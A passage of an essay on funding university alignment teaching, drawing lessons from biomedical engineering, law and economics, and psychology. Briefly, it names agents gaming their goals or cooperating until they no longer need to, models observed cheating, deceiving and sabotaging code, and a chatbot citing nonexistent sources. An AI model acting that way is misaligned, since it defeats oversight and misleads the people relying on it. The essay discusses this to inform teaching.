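- how an agent can satisfy the goal it was given in a way that its designers never wanted
- how an agent might cooperate until it no longer needs to, and what this implies for human oversight
- whether an agent that perfectly fulfils its goal can be evil, or whether its designers are responsible

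These are mostly the older arguments about idealised agents, which few of the dedicated alignment courses cover and which BlueDot has cut back. Pisan introduced them with a free game and a short paper. The exercise illustrates the arguments well but gives no evidence for them, since Lantz wrote the game's rules and a human player provides the drive to make paperclips. A lecturer could follow it with a real experiment on a trained model and ask students where the model behaved differently from the game's paperclip maker.

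Starting with alignment also protected it from being cut. Pisan had planned for students to build a small language model from scratch in weeks five to eight, but class time ran short and he used those weeks for their team projects instead. New material is easy to drop when it comes near the end of a term, which is where the Texas course puts its alignment week.

Pisan's experience is also a warning for lecturers who know little about alignment and might ask a chatbot to write the session for them. He used Google's Gemini to generate three class exercises on the ethics of AI in education, and later checked the three outside sources it cited. One was a real paper that didn't contain the finding attributed to it, one was a framework that the named organisation had never published, and he could not find the third.

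### Are universities too slow?

Michael Horn, who studies education trends at Harvard, told the Los Angeles Times that a new programme could be out of date by the time a university had written and approved it. USC began working on AI degrees six or seven years ago, starting with a degree run jointly with its business school.

AI could change a great deal before the first students finish Chicago's degree. The university announced the degree in September 2026 and will admit its first students in autumn 2027. They should graduate around June 2028, 21 months after the announcement. METR reported in 2026 that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 5.8 times in those 21 months, including more than three times before the first class. Models could complete tasks more than 50 times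 as long by graduation.

This calculation is not a forecast, because it assumes that a recent rate will continue for almost two years, when it could slow down or speed up. METR also measures mostly software tasks, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Task length also doesn't measure how quickly a syllabus goes out of date. An AI that can work alone for weeks would make some lectures obsolete and others more urgent, particularly those on supervising work that people can't easily check.

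The usual reply is that methods and mathematics go out of date more slowly than findings. ACM similarly describes theory as essential for a long career and tools as preparation for a first job. The history of computing partly supports this claim. Discrete mathematics was in the core curriculum in 1968 and is there now, and the 2023 committee defended search, one of the oldest topics in AI, because modern methods still depend on it. But Eaton and Epstein saw language models become widely used in the 18 months between the first draft and the final version, so the committee had to add them.

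In an alignment course, the share of tasks on which a particular model cheats may be out of date within months. Students should find it useful for much longer to know how to design a fair comparison and to understand the probability theory behind Grosse's idealised planners. Betley's comparison, for example, used a second model trained on similar code that users had requested for a good reason. A lecturer could examine students mainly on the longer-lasting material and change the examples every year, which usually requires no new approval.

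But this reply is weaker for alignment than for most of computing, because many alignment methods are only a few years old. A 2024 course built around sparse autoencoders would have taught a technique that a leading team had moved away from by 2025. Even a well-chosen method may be less useful if AI systems do most of the experiments by 2028, although someone would still need to judge whether those experiments were sound.

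The reply also does not address when graduates would become available. Someone who thinks the critical period for alignment will be over by 2028 has little reason to fund a degree whose first students graduate that summer. They could still fund a week on alignment in an existing course, since a lecturer could teach it next term.

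## Biomedical engineering: a discipline built with foundation money

The Whitaker Foundation tried to build the whole discipline of biomedical engineering, which applies engineering to medicine and biology, whereas Open Philanthropy paid for alignment courses one at a time. Whitaker spent more than $700 million on the field, funding everything from professors' first research projects to the buildings they worked in, and closed in 2006 as planned. That was over 1,000 times the known cost of Open Philanthropy's 17 course awards. The foundation's history is probably the best evidence for premise 3, that money can get universities to teach a subject. It also tests premise 4, because universities gave degrees in biomedical engineering for decades before anyone had established what all its graduates should know.

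### What the foundation paid for

Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who built a large electrical connector company, died in 1975. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006), he and his wife Helen left the Whitaker Foundation $131 million, and it eventually gave universities $825 million, not all of it for biomedical engineering. He disliked bureaucracy and had suggested that the foundation spend all its money within 40 years of his death.

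At the time, engineers who wanted to work on medical problems had trouble getting research grants. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed Into Existence*, an admiring account, explains that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) regularly rejected proposals with a lot of engineering because it thought they belonged with the National Science Foundation, which thought proposals with a lot of medicine belonged with the NIH.

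The foundation decided in 1991 to close in 2006 and raised its spending to about $70 million a year, as Bloom reported in *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (2005). Over those 15 years it gave $275 million to young researchers. One of them, Peter Ma, told Bloom that he had not been ready to compete for NIH money when he got his Whitaker grant, and that the grant helped him move on to NIH funding. *BME education after Whitaker*, a set of slides from shortly before the closure, reports over 1,300 research grants to young professors and over 400 fellowships for graduate students.

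The foundation also paid universities to hire professors and write curricula. It set up company internships for students at 33 universities and helped construct 13 buildings. Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* (2003) describes a building grant from the final round, in which five universities shared $17 million.

The Whitaker Foundation's largest grants came with conditions. The foundation preferred departments to programmes, in which professors from several departments teach a degree together. Milgrom's *Early and often* describes how this preference affected the University of Michigan, which had run a bioengineering programme since the 1960s. In the mid-1990s its leaders sought Whitaker funding, won $3 million, and opened a department in 1996.

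The foundation also expected universities to match its money, or come close, so that they would keep paying for the subject after its support ended. The University of Pennsylvania promised $42.8 million alongside a $14 million award, according to Penn Today's *Whitaker Foundation Announces $14 Million Grants To Support Research, Education*. A university that contributes three times as much as the funder is unlikely to abandon the subject when the grant ends. But it may have wanted to expand the subject anyway, so a large match is poor evidence that the grant created the department.

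### How much of the growth the money caused

Biomedical engineering grew greatly in these years. The table combines figures from Philanthropy Roundtable and three other sources. The Biomedical Engineering Society's *Celebrating 35 years of Biomedical Engineering* counts programmes that award degrees at any level. An article published by EMBS, a society for engineers who work in medicine and biology, counts accredited undergraduate programmes, meaning those whose quality an outside body has checked. So does Linsenmeier and Saterbak's *Fifty Years of Biomedical Engineering Undergraduate Education* (2020).

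| Measure (United States) | Before the large grants | Near the end of the foundation | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments | 22 (early 1990s) | About 80 | No figure |
| Degree programmes at any level | About 40 (1975), about 50 (1990) | Over 100 (2003) | No figure |
| Accredited undergraduate programmes | 20 (1992) | 33 (2002) | 87 (2012), 118 (2020) |

Sources disagree about how many departments the foundation was responsible for. The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits it with 30 and Purdue University with 38, while Duke University's *Whitaker Foundation and Helen F. Whitaker Fund* says more than 75. The last figure is almost certainly too high, since it would mean the foundation had established nearly every department in the country, including those that predated its large grants. Even the lower figures include cases like Michigan, where the money turned an existing programme into a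 department.

Extending the earlier trend gives a rough estimate of the foundation's effect. The number of degree programmes rose by about ten between 1975 and 1990. At that rate there would have been about 59 by 2003, at least 40 fewer than there were. But other things also changed after 1990. Peter Katona, the foundation's last president, wrote in the Biomedical Engineering Society's history that the main reason for the boom was the advance of biology, followed by students' growing interest. He also noted that the medical industry had begun to hire biomedical engineers, and said only that the foundation had "accelerated the process".

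Katona's account is more believable because he claimed less than readers might expect. However, he wrote it when the foundation was about to close, and he had a reason to reassure his colleagues that they could manage without it. Shu Chien, a bioengineering professor at the University of California, San Diego, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the field would have developed without Whitaker but would have taken 20 more years to get as far. His figure is a guess, but the two men agree that the foundation sped up a development that was already likely.

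Universities that received no grants opened departments too. Katona attributed this to the foundation's example, but it could equally show that universities were starting departments for other reasons. The best test would compare universities that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. That comparison is difficult because the foundation had enough money during the 1990s stock market boom to fund virtually every proposal that reviewers rated highly, so the universities it turned down were probably weaker candidates from the start.

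### Whether the subject had a core of its own

The earliest programmes mostly used courses that other departments already taught and added a few of their own. This was cheap, but it left open whether biomedical engineering was a subject in its own right or a combination of existing ones. Its professors even spent much of the late 1970s and 1980s arguing over whether to call it bioengineering or biomedical engineering.

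*BME education after Whitaker* describes two ways to design the degree. Under the older "bridge" philosophy, students train as engineers and learn enough about the body to work on medical problems. An electrical engineer might study the heart to design a pacemaker. Under the "integrative" philosophy, which became popular in the late 1990s, students learn engineering and the life sciences as one subject, with much more cell biology and genetics. The slides present both as appropriate, differing only in emphasis. In practice, though, a course in genetics may replace one in circuit design.

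The foundation paid for two summits on biomedical engineering education, in 2000 and 2005. After the second, educators published a series of papers on teaching particular parts of the subject, including imaging, biological signals, cellular engineering and laboratory work. A lecturer could use one of these papers without first deciding which philosophy was right.

The most systematic attempt to find a core came from VaNTH, a group funded by the National Science Foundation, with researchers at Vanderbilt, Northwestern, the University of Texas at Austin, Harvard and MIT. *VaNTH Biomedical Engineering Key Content Survey, Part Two* (Gatchell and Linsenmeier, 2007) describes how the group used a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers before each new round.

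In 2004, 77 academics and 47 people from industry rated the importance of 274 concepts for every biomedical engineering student on a scale of 1 to 5. VaNTH recommended a concept for the core if at least half its ratings were 4 or 5 and at least three-quarters were 3 or higher. 166 concepts passed, 105 needed another look, and three failed. VaNTH had included those three as checks, expecting everyone to rate them very low. One was artificial intelligence, including neural networks, so even a careful survey of experts can go out of date.

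The second round began in 2006, and 99 people had completed it by the following March. They reconsidered 59 of the undecided concepts, all from engineering, and had to explain any rating outside the middle half of the earlier answers. Ratings rose significantly for 23 concepts and fell significantly for 14. Some of these changes may be due to the method, since participants could avoid writing an explanation by choosing a more typical rating.

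Academics and employers agreed more than one might expect, with six concepts appearing in both groups' top ten, including hypothesis testing, descriptive statistics and the strength of materials. Employers' other choices included product specification, while academics' included electrical circuits and fluid flow. Both groups wanted students to know something about many areas.

They agreed less about which whole courses to require. Of the 32 people who commented on vector calculus, 28 wanted to require it. Of the 38 who commented on a first course in organic chemistry, 19 wanted to require it, 12 were against and seven were unsure. One opponent from industry wrote, "Took it, have NEVER used it." About two-thirds of participants wanted students to specialise through a formal track, such as electrical engineering or tissue engineering, and the rest preferred recommended courses or a free choice.

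The survey had some influence. Ohio State, Carnegie Mellon and Florida Gulf Coast University used the first results to design new programmes, and Northwestern made biomechanics compulsory and dropped part of its organic chemistry. But respondents could call a concept important without deciding what to drop to make room for it, so a department can't tell from the list of 166 recommended concepts what to cut. The computing committee, by contrast, had to fit its core into a fixed number of hours.

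### What the universities required

VaNTH researchers also checked what universities already required. Gatchell and Linsenmeier (2014), in *Similarities and Differences in Undergraduate Biomedical Engineering Curricula in the United States*, examined 71 programmes from 2004, 40 of them accredited. At least 90 per cent of the accredited programmes required mechanics, physiology and design. At least 75 per cent required further biology, circuits, computing, statistics, materials and instrumentation. When the researchers re-examined 16 of the 71 programmes in 2013, the requirements had changed very little.

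They concluded that this core had evolved without any organisation trying to specify it. This is further evidence against the strict version of premise 4. Universities had taught the subject since the 1960s, and their requirements became similar while professors were still arguing about chemistry and specialisation. Some disagreement has continued, and *Investigation of Factors Promoting Competitive Candidates for Entry Level Bioengineering Positions* (2018) still called for standard curricula.

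But the conclusion understates the influence of accreditation. ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, requires every engineering student to complete a major design project. Biomedical engineering departments leaned towards research, and many let students do a research project in their final year instead. *BME education after Whitaker* told departments that such a project no longer counted unless it included design. In 2004, two of the accredited programmes had no identifiable design course, but all 16 programmes in the 2013 sample had one.

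ABET also has criteria specifically for biomedical engineering, which by 2014 required students to apply engineering, physiology and statistics, take measurements from living systems, and solve problems involving interactions between living and non-living things. Departments could meet these criteria in different ways and still have room for their own specialities, so accreditors narrowed the curriculum without settling the argument between the bridge and integrative philosophies.

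Many employers hire only engineers with accredited degrees, which gives departments a strong reason to meet ABET's criteria. Alignment has no equivalent of ABET. A group of universities that wanted one could start by agreeing on what graduates should be able to do, such as design a fair test of whether a model cheats, and let each department choose its courses.

### Too broad for employers

Both groups in the VaNTH survey wanted breadth, but breadth has also been the main complaint about graduates. In the EMBS article, Stuart Gallant, who had hired engineers for medical device companies for 35 years, said that biomedical engineering graduates could do laboratory analysis but "can't design circuits, software, or algorithms". Another EMBS article calls them the engineering equivalent of a jack-of-all-trades. It describes a Cornell graduate who, like most of her friends, could not find a job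 in the field, but she graduated in 2009, during a recession, when many engineers had trouble finding work.

The typical curriculum makes the complaint plausible. In 2004, the median accredited programme required 129 credit hours and left only 12 of them, about four courses, for electives or specialisation in science and engineering. A mechanical engineering student would have spent far longer on mechanics than a biomedical engineering student did.

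But not every employer agreed with Gallant. Judson Laabs of Baxter Healthcare preferred biomedical engineers for jobs that involve a whole device, because he found them flexible and aware of the risks to patients. A small survey of 13 managers in the industry also suggests that a lack of technical depth was only part of the problem. All 13 valued communication skills, and 11 valued practical experience and knowledge of the industry's business practices. A graduate in electrical engineering might lack these too.

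Universities also produced more biomedical engineering graduates than there were projected job openings for biomedical engineers. The US government counted 19,400 biomedical engineers in 2012 and expected 24,600 by 2022, an increase of 5,200 in ten years. American universities awarded 4,374 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2012 alone. *Implementation of a Biomedical Research Training Program for Early-Stage Undergraduate Students* gives a later projection of about 1,300 openings a year, including those created by retirements.

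Many graduates never looked for a job in biomedical engineering, so most were not unemployed. In a 2007 survey of 35 institutions, 41 per cent of graduates continued their education, 33 per cent found jobs, 7 per cent were still looking, and the outcome for 16 per cent was unknown. Many used the degree to prepare for medicine or research. This was a valuable use of it, but not what they would have expected after reading in a magazine that biomedical engineering was the best career in America.

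VaNTH asked whether an agreed core would improve graduates' job prospects in industry. Gatchell and Linsenmeier report that about 65 per cent thought so, but most of them chose "somewhat", and only 23 of the 97 who answered chose "very much" or "completely". A shared curriculum lets employers know what graduates have learned, but this does little for graduates if employers want something else.

This is a reason for caution about premise 1 in the case of alignment. The people who funded and taught biomedical engineering were right that medicine needed engineers, but that did not mean industry needed thousands of new graduates with a general degree each year. An alignment degree that covers a little of everything could likewise produce more applicants who know only the basics. A student who combined a few alignment courses with full training in machine learning or mathematics would probably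 find work more easily.

### What happened when the money ended

Biomedical engineering clearly survived the foundation's closure. Accredited programmes rose from 33 in 2002 to 87 in 2012. Some of this increase was delayed growth from the Whitaker years, because ABET accredits a programme only after its first students have graduated. The number kept rising after 2012, though Linsenmeier and Saterbak thought it was levelling off at 118 by 2020. These national totals could hide a few closures.

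Departments still had some outside support. The foundation began talking to other funders in the mid-1990s, and the Wallace H. Coulter Foundation and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute later made grants in the field. Coulter awarded Michigan $5 million in 2005 and $10 million in 2011. The university's engineering and medical schools matched the second award, and in 2012 the department became a joint department of the two schools.

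The US government contributed much more. In 2000 it created an NIH institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering, which expected to award $270 million in 2006, nearly four times what Whitaker had spent in a typical year near the end of its life. *BME 2.0* says the growth Whitaker paid for probably led to the institute's creation. If so, this may have been the foundation's most valuable achievement. But because the institute was also funding the field, nobody knows how the departments would have managed if outside funding had stopped.

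Universities kept paying for their own professors and buildings, but they had less reason to pay for shared work, which did less well. Department chairs and the engineering education society took over the summits, with a federal grant for the one in 2008, according to the grant database Grantome. The next summit took place in 2019. VaNTH's federal funding also ended, and when Gatchell and Linsenmeier wanted to update their study of 71 programmes, they could afford to examine only 16.

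The loss of grants for young researchers caused the most concern. The Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* reported fears that the closure would leave scientists without support. Darrell Irvine, who received one of the last research grants in 2003, told Bloom that the NIH would have been extremely unlikely to fund his work at that stage. Established professors could apply to the new institute, but new researchers with little data had lost a funder willing to take a chance on them.

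### What carries over to alignment

Michigan's $3 million helped start only one department, at a university that had already taught the subject for more than thirty years. The same sum would have paid for 60 courses at the top of Open Philanthropy's usual range. A funder who wants alignment departments should expect to spend millions on each and to continue for a decade or more. A funder with less money would do better to support individual professors than to spread small grants across many universities in the hope that departments will follow.

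The order in which Whitaker spent its money is also worth copying. The foundation supported young researchers from the start and paid for departments mainly later, when there were more people to staff them. Don Giddens, dean of engineering at Georgia Tech, thought that the research grants made people take the field seriously and that the departments made it permanent. The alignment course grants, by contrast, paid for teaching by the few professors who could already teach the subject.

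A funder could also adapt the matching condition, for example by paying a new alignment professor's salary for five years if the university agreed to pay it afterwards. Universities with little interest in the subject would refuse, so the funder would avoid paying for a professorship in name only.

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), written for Open Philanthropy, gives this approach some wider support. Muehlhauser studied philanthropists' attempts to build other fields, including bioethics and the study of ageing. He found that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. But they don't work for every field. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which he also studied, have not become ordinary university subjects.

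Alignment differs from biomedical engineering in two ways that money may not overcome. AI companies want to hire the people who could teach alignment, and can pay them far more than a university can. Companies were already making medical devices when Whitaker died, but they were slow to hire biomedical engineers and did not depend on the new departments' professors for research. Biomedical engineering also had decades to develop, which alignment may not have if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

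The greatest difference between the two fields is how much a new department could borrow from existing ones. When biomedical engineering began, other departments already taught mechanics, circuits and physiology, and the material was well established. Professors argued over how much of each to include. An alignment department could borrow courses in machine learning, statistics and computer security, which would fill a large part of a degree. But no other department teaches people how to supervise a system that understands its work better than they do, so the professors would have to write that course themselves while researchers still disagree about whether any of the proposed methods would work.

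## Law and economics: donor money in a contested subject

The John M. Olin Foundation funded law and economics, a subject that many law professors disliked. John Olin, who had made his fortune in ammunition and chemicals, wanted to defend free enterprise. His foundation spent about $68 million on the subject before it closed in 2005, roughly a tenth of what the Whitaker Foundation spent on biomedical engineering, which hardly anyone objected to.

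Scholars in law and economics use economic theory to work out how people respond to legal rules, and often judge the rules by whether they are efficient. They might hold, for example, that a railway is negligent if it failed to remove a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 accident when doing so would have cost less than $1,000.

By the late 1970s, the work of Richard Posner, a law professor at Chicago, had caused a vigorous controversy in law schools, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Philosophy*. One objection, according to The American Prospect, is that anyone who accepts economists' definition of efficiency is at a disadvantage in defending regulation. Economists call a market efficient when people are free to make every deal that benefits both sides, and regulation prevents some of those deals.

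### Henry Manne's courses for professors

Henry Manne, a lawyer who had also studied economics, did more than anyone else to organise the subject. In 1965 he persuaded the national associations of law schools and economists to set up a joint committee. Gindis and Medema (2025) argue in *One Man a Committee Does Not Make* that he was trying to promote a particular kind of law and economics more than general cooperation between the two professions. ProMarket's *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law & Economics* (2025) calls the committee a failed venture that laid the foundations for his later success.

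In 1971 Manne started a summer school that taught economics to law professors. This was a cheap way to get a new subject into universities, because the professors already had posts and could use the material in their existing courses. George Mason University still runs a programme in his name. In June 2025 it taught law to economics professors for nearly two weeks at a hotel in Utah, according to the Law & Economics Center's *Law Institute for Economics Professors* (2025).

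Manne found it harder to build a whole institution. A literature review by the Urban Institute compares three of his attempts. At the University of Rochester, the administration and much of the faculty supported him, but he could not raise enough money. At Emory University he had Olin's money but too little support from the administration. He succeeded at George Mason, where he became dean of the law school. These three cases suggest, but can't prove, that a donor needs a willing university as well as a capable organiser.

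Law schools also had their own reasons to want the subject. *Gindis and Medema on Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines* (2026) summarises research that attributes Manne's success partly to widespread demand for social science in law schools. A rival movement, which applied sociology to law, had failed to establish itself there. The economist Tyler Cowen adds, in Crooked Timber's *Teles Seminar*, that law schools had begun to care more about research, which favoured a subject with ready-made methods for producing papers. Olin's money, like Whitaker's, probably sped up a change that had other causes.

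### What the Olin Foundation paid for

Olin began funding the subject in 1974 with $100,000 for a centre that Manne ran at the University of Miami, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. The foundation later concentrated on the most prestigious law schools. DeSmog's *Beyond Koch* (2016), quoting Jane Mayer's *Dark Money*, a critical book about conservative donors, reports that Harvard received more than $10 million, and Columbia, Cornell, Georgetown and Virginia more than $2 million each. It also reports that Olin paid 83 per cent of the costs of all law and economics programmes in American law schools from 1985 to 1989.

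Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift* puts the school's total at $8.2 million. By then, the programme had hosted talks by 135 scholars, produced 296 working papers and awarded 369 research grants to professors and students. Harvard Law School (2003) reports that the money also supported the development of new teaching at Harvard.

James Piereson, who directed the foundation, chose elite universities because others copied them, an approach he called the beachhead strategy. He told the New York Times that he saw law and economics "as a way into the law schools" and that economic analysis tends to make people more conservative (DeParle, 2005, *Goals Reached, Donor on Right Closes Up Shop*). *UnKoch My Campus Briefing on Jane Mayer's "Dark Money"* (Gibson, 2016) quotes him as saying that a dean would reject a programme in conservative constitutional law but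 be much more open to law and economics. Piereson's meaning is clear, although Gibson was campaigning against conservative donors and chose his quotations accordingly.

Few law schools turned the money down. UCLA is the best-known exception. Mayer recounts that its law school gave up its Olin programme because it thought the foundation was using students' need for money to draw them towards an ideology. The foundation itself ended its programmes at Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, after spending more than $500,000 at each, because it thought they had too little impact.

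Some of Olin's money changed very little. By 2000, 61 former Olin fellows from Yale were law professors, which the foundation counted as a success. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the main history of the subject, Steven Teles doubts that it was, because many of these students would have done well anyway. A former fellow argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics* that Olin's money replaced aid the fellows would have received from Yale, which gave financial aid only according to need. Yale could then spend the savings on things Olin would have disliked. Steven Byrnes had the same worry about funding for alignment.

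The programmes lasted. Stanford's was still awarding grants in 2024–25, according to Stanford Law School's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics*, about two decades after the foundation closed.

### What two weeks of economics did to judges

From 1976 to 1998 Manne's centre also taught economics to federal judges. It invited them to a beachside hotel for two weeks, paid their expenses and let them bring their families. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal who served on the Supreme Court, wrote that the teaching was "far more intense than the Florida sun". Companies and conservative foundations provided much of the money. Manne asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing antitrust law in his letters, and all of them paid. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

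*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) tested whether the course affected judges' decisions. It combined attendance records with about 200,000 appeal court cases and a million criminal sentences from the lower federal courts. It measured economic language by how closely the wording of a judge's opinions resembled a list of terms such as "transaction costs" and "externality".

The researchers left judges who never took the course out of the main comparison, because those judges differed from the ones who did. They examined how each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. For about a decade the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly a matter of luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges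 are unlikely to have received different kinds of cases after the course.

| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal court opinions | Up by about 0.3 standard deviations in the short run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up by 16–17 percentage points |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up by 30 points in the short run, and by 5 on the lowest estimate |
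| Conservative votes in other cases | No clear change |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up by about 6 points |
| Length of prison sentences | Up by about 20 per cent |

These are large effects for a two-week course, but some are better supported than others. The figures for conservative votes come from a sample of only 5 per cent of cases. In several versions of the analysis, though not in others, judges' votes on regulatory agencies were already changing before they took the course, so some may have attended because their views were shifting. The study also provides little evidence about long-run effects, because the comparison judges took the course too.

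Using their lowest estimate, Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could account for about a tenth of the rise in conservative voting by appeal judges between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

After the course, the judges used more economic concepts but no more statistical language, and possibly less. They seem to have learned a way of thinking about cases rather than how to check the evidence behind an economic claim. A short alignment course could easily have the same result, leaving officials able to talk about deceptive models but unable to judge an experiment on one.

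Manne taught nothing that mainstream economists would have considered unsound, and he invited liberal lecturers as well as conservatives. But the law professor George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that Manne gave the liberals topics on which their politics hardly mattered. Paul Samuelson, one of the most famous liberal economists, usually talked about personal investment. A list of guest speakers with opposing views is therefore poor evidence that a course is balanced, unless the teacher asks them to speak on the points they dispute.

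### Can a donor make a view look like settled knowledge?

The judges' course shows that a donor can influence opinions without paying anyone to say anything false. The donor only has to fund one respectable approach so generously that students take it for the whole subject. Piereson advised donors not to reserve a professorship for someone or dictate an appointment, because this would cause a fierce controversy. He thought they should find sympathetic professors who already had posts and pay to extend their influence. A student at such a university would see only that some professors had more fellowships and conferences to offer than others.

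Defenders of the donors reply that critics who trace the money are avoiding the arguments. The John Locke Foundation's *Martin Center Column Questions Claims About Higher Education's Rightward Transformation* (2019) makes this charge against the Urban Institute's review. Reason's *A New Study Utterly Fails to Demonstrate the Sinister Effects* points out that free-market foundations supported scholars as eminent as Posner and the Nobel laureate Gary Becker. Both organisations favour free markets, but they are right that a donor's motives don't make an idea false.

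Better evidence for the reply comes from people who did not share Olin's politics. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* cites praise for the subject from Bruce Ackerman, a liberal professor at Yale. Teles found that Olin had very little control over how elite law schools used its money, and that moderate liberals increasingly dominated the subject as it became more like academic economics. Naidu and Ash, two of the three economists who measured the effect of Manne's course on judges, write in *As if the Last 30 Years Never Happened* (2018) that conservative foundations and political entrepreneurs created law and economics, and that left-wing scholars' suspicion of it is understandable. But they propose renewing the subject with more recent economics rather than abandoning it.

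Money alone can't explain this success either. Piereson compared the main conservative foundations with an equal number of liberal ones and found that the liberal ones spent twelve times as much each year. That was his own count and covered all their causes, not just law schools, but it suggests that the ideas had some appeal of their own.

However, the correction came slowly. Ash and colleagues note that a course based on recent research would be quite different, because the subject is now more empirical and pays more attention to how people actually behave. A judge who attended in 1978 learned the simpler theory of the time and may have applied it for decades. If alignment researchers eventually correct a bias in what universities teach, the correction will come too late for graduates who already work for governments or AI companies.

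### The same objection to money for AI safety

Critics of AI safety funding have made a similar argument. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote in Wired in 2022 that billionaires associated with effective altruism had steered AI research towards speculative future systems and away from people AI was already harming. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that the movement supported student groups at Stanford and other elite universities, and that critics thought this distracted students from present harms such as bias. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in the journal First Monday in 2024 that AI safety's forums, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another, so outsiders need to understand this community before they can evaluate its claims.

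Part of Gebru's objection has weakened since then, because researchers have observed existing models cheating, deceiving and sabotaging code. But those findings don't show that universities should spend more time on AI takeover than on surveillance or discrimination. Funders influence that choice by deciding which courses to pay for. The word "alignment" also works rather like "efficiency" in law and economics. If a course defines alignment as preventing AI from taking over, a student who cares more about AI's effects on society will seem to be changing the subject.

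Open Philanthropy says it looks for important problems that others neglect, which is a reasonable way for a donor to choose a cause. It has also paid for disagreement, whereas Olin is not known to have offered prizes for essays against free markets. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest for arguments that might change its views on AI, and gave one of the top prizes to Quintin Pope for an essay rejecting Nate Soares's argument from evolution.

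Open Philanthropy was also more explicit about its aims than Olin. Piereson valued law and economics because it seemed neutral, whereas Open Philanthropy stated in its call for alignment courses that they should discuss risks to human survival. Departments that accepted the money therefore knew what the funder cared about.

The course grants also welcomed critical approaches, but this was not enough. The only known award with an openly critical title is Warsaw's, for a critical introduction to effective altruism, and it equals about 1 per cent of the known cost of the other 17. Some of the other courses may have included plenty of criticism, but sceptics have little reason to apply to a funder whose main concern they reject. The funder also chose the list of topics, so a professor could get a grant and argue that the risk of extinction was exaggerated, but could not get one to teach about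 bias instead.

The reply that saved law and economics also works for parts of alignment. Other researchers, and even applicants to Barak's seminar, reproduced versions of Betley's result on insecure code. Someone who dislikes effective altruism can run the same experiment and get the same result. Companies train models on human feedback whether or not their engineers worry about AI takeover. Estimates of the chance of extinction have not been tested in these ways, so a donor's influence is most worrying when a course teaches one as established fact.

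### Safeguards

The most common safeguard is to give donors no say over appointments or syllabuses. West Virginia University broke this rule when it accepted $965,000 from the Charles Koch Foundation for a centre on free enterprise and gave the foundation a say over which professors the money funded. An alignment funder can follow this rule and still ask for a reading list before making a grant, as Open Philanthropy did, but it should not be able to change the list afterwards.

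Universities can also publish their contracts with donors. George Mason reviewed hundreds of its donor agreements in 2018 for signs of undue influence, according to AAUP's *Protecting Academic Freedom*, which argues for more transparency. Basken (2019) reports in *University donations* that the university's president then promised clear written rules to protect academic freedom. The same openness should apply to a teacher's part-time job at an AI company.

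Neither safeguard would have stopped Olin, because its influence came from choosing which subject and which professors to support. It had little control over its elite programmes and did not need it. When one foundation pays 83 per cent of a subject's costs, professors know they need its approval. A university can reduce this kind of influence by finding several funders with different interests. The British government's Alignment Project was a large alternative to private donors, but only for research.

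A university could also ask donors to contribute to a common fund and let its own committee choose among course proposals. The committee could include someone who doubts that alignment deserves a course. Donors would lose some control, and the committee might choose courses they find dull or mistaken. But a professor could then criticise a donor's views without worrying about the next grant, which a donor cannot guarantee just by inviting criticism.

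## Psychology: a standard course without a shared theory

Unlike the professors whom the Olin Foundation supported, psychologists do not share a theory. Yet American universities teach introductory psychology to an estimated 1.2 to 1.6 million students, according to McGill University's *A new model for teaching Intro Psych*. *The Introductory Psychology Census* (Richmond, Boysen and colleagues, 2021) reports that 99 per cent of American undergraduate psychology programmes offer the course. The course is therefore a good test of premise 4, that a course requires experts to agree on what is correct.

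### How little psychologists agree on

Zagaria, Andò and Zennaro (2020), in *Psychology: A Giant with Feet of Clay*, looked up 18 basic terms in 11 popular introductory textbooks and a dictionary of psychology. Most defined psychology as the scientific study of mind and behaviour, but half did not define "mind" and half did not define "behaviour". Definitions of intelligence varied so much that the researchers found them nearly impossible to summarise. They concluded that psychology is pre-paradigmatic and proposed evolutionary psychology as the framework to unite it. Many alignment researchers also call their own field pre-paradigmatic.

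A reply, *Psychology's Status as a Science*, accepts that psychologists use inconsistent terms and theories but denies that this makes some sciences more scientific than others. The lack of a shared definition may also matter less than it seems, since biologists can teach genetics without agreeing on what life is.

Psychologists have also lost confidence in many of their findings. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three journals. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had statistically significant results, which would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Only 36 per cent of the repeats did, and the effects found in the repeats were on average about half as large as in the originals.

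The replication rate depends on what counts as success, and *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* gives a range of 36 to 68 per cent. An earlier project had 10 successes out of 13, according to *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?*. Most of the 100 studies were not textbook material. In Macmillan Learning's *The Reproductibility Project and Textbook Reporting of Psychological Science*, a textbook author reports that his book cited only three of them. One replicated, one failed, and one produced too little data to tell.

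### Agreeing on chapters

Psychology had its own period of rival schools, and the standard course grew out of the textbooks that followed. *Instructional Manuals of Boundary-Work*, a history of these books, describes a move towards encyclopedic texts, which allowed textbooks to become much alike from the 1970s. An author who gives each subject a chapter doesn't have to decide which theory of the mind is right.

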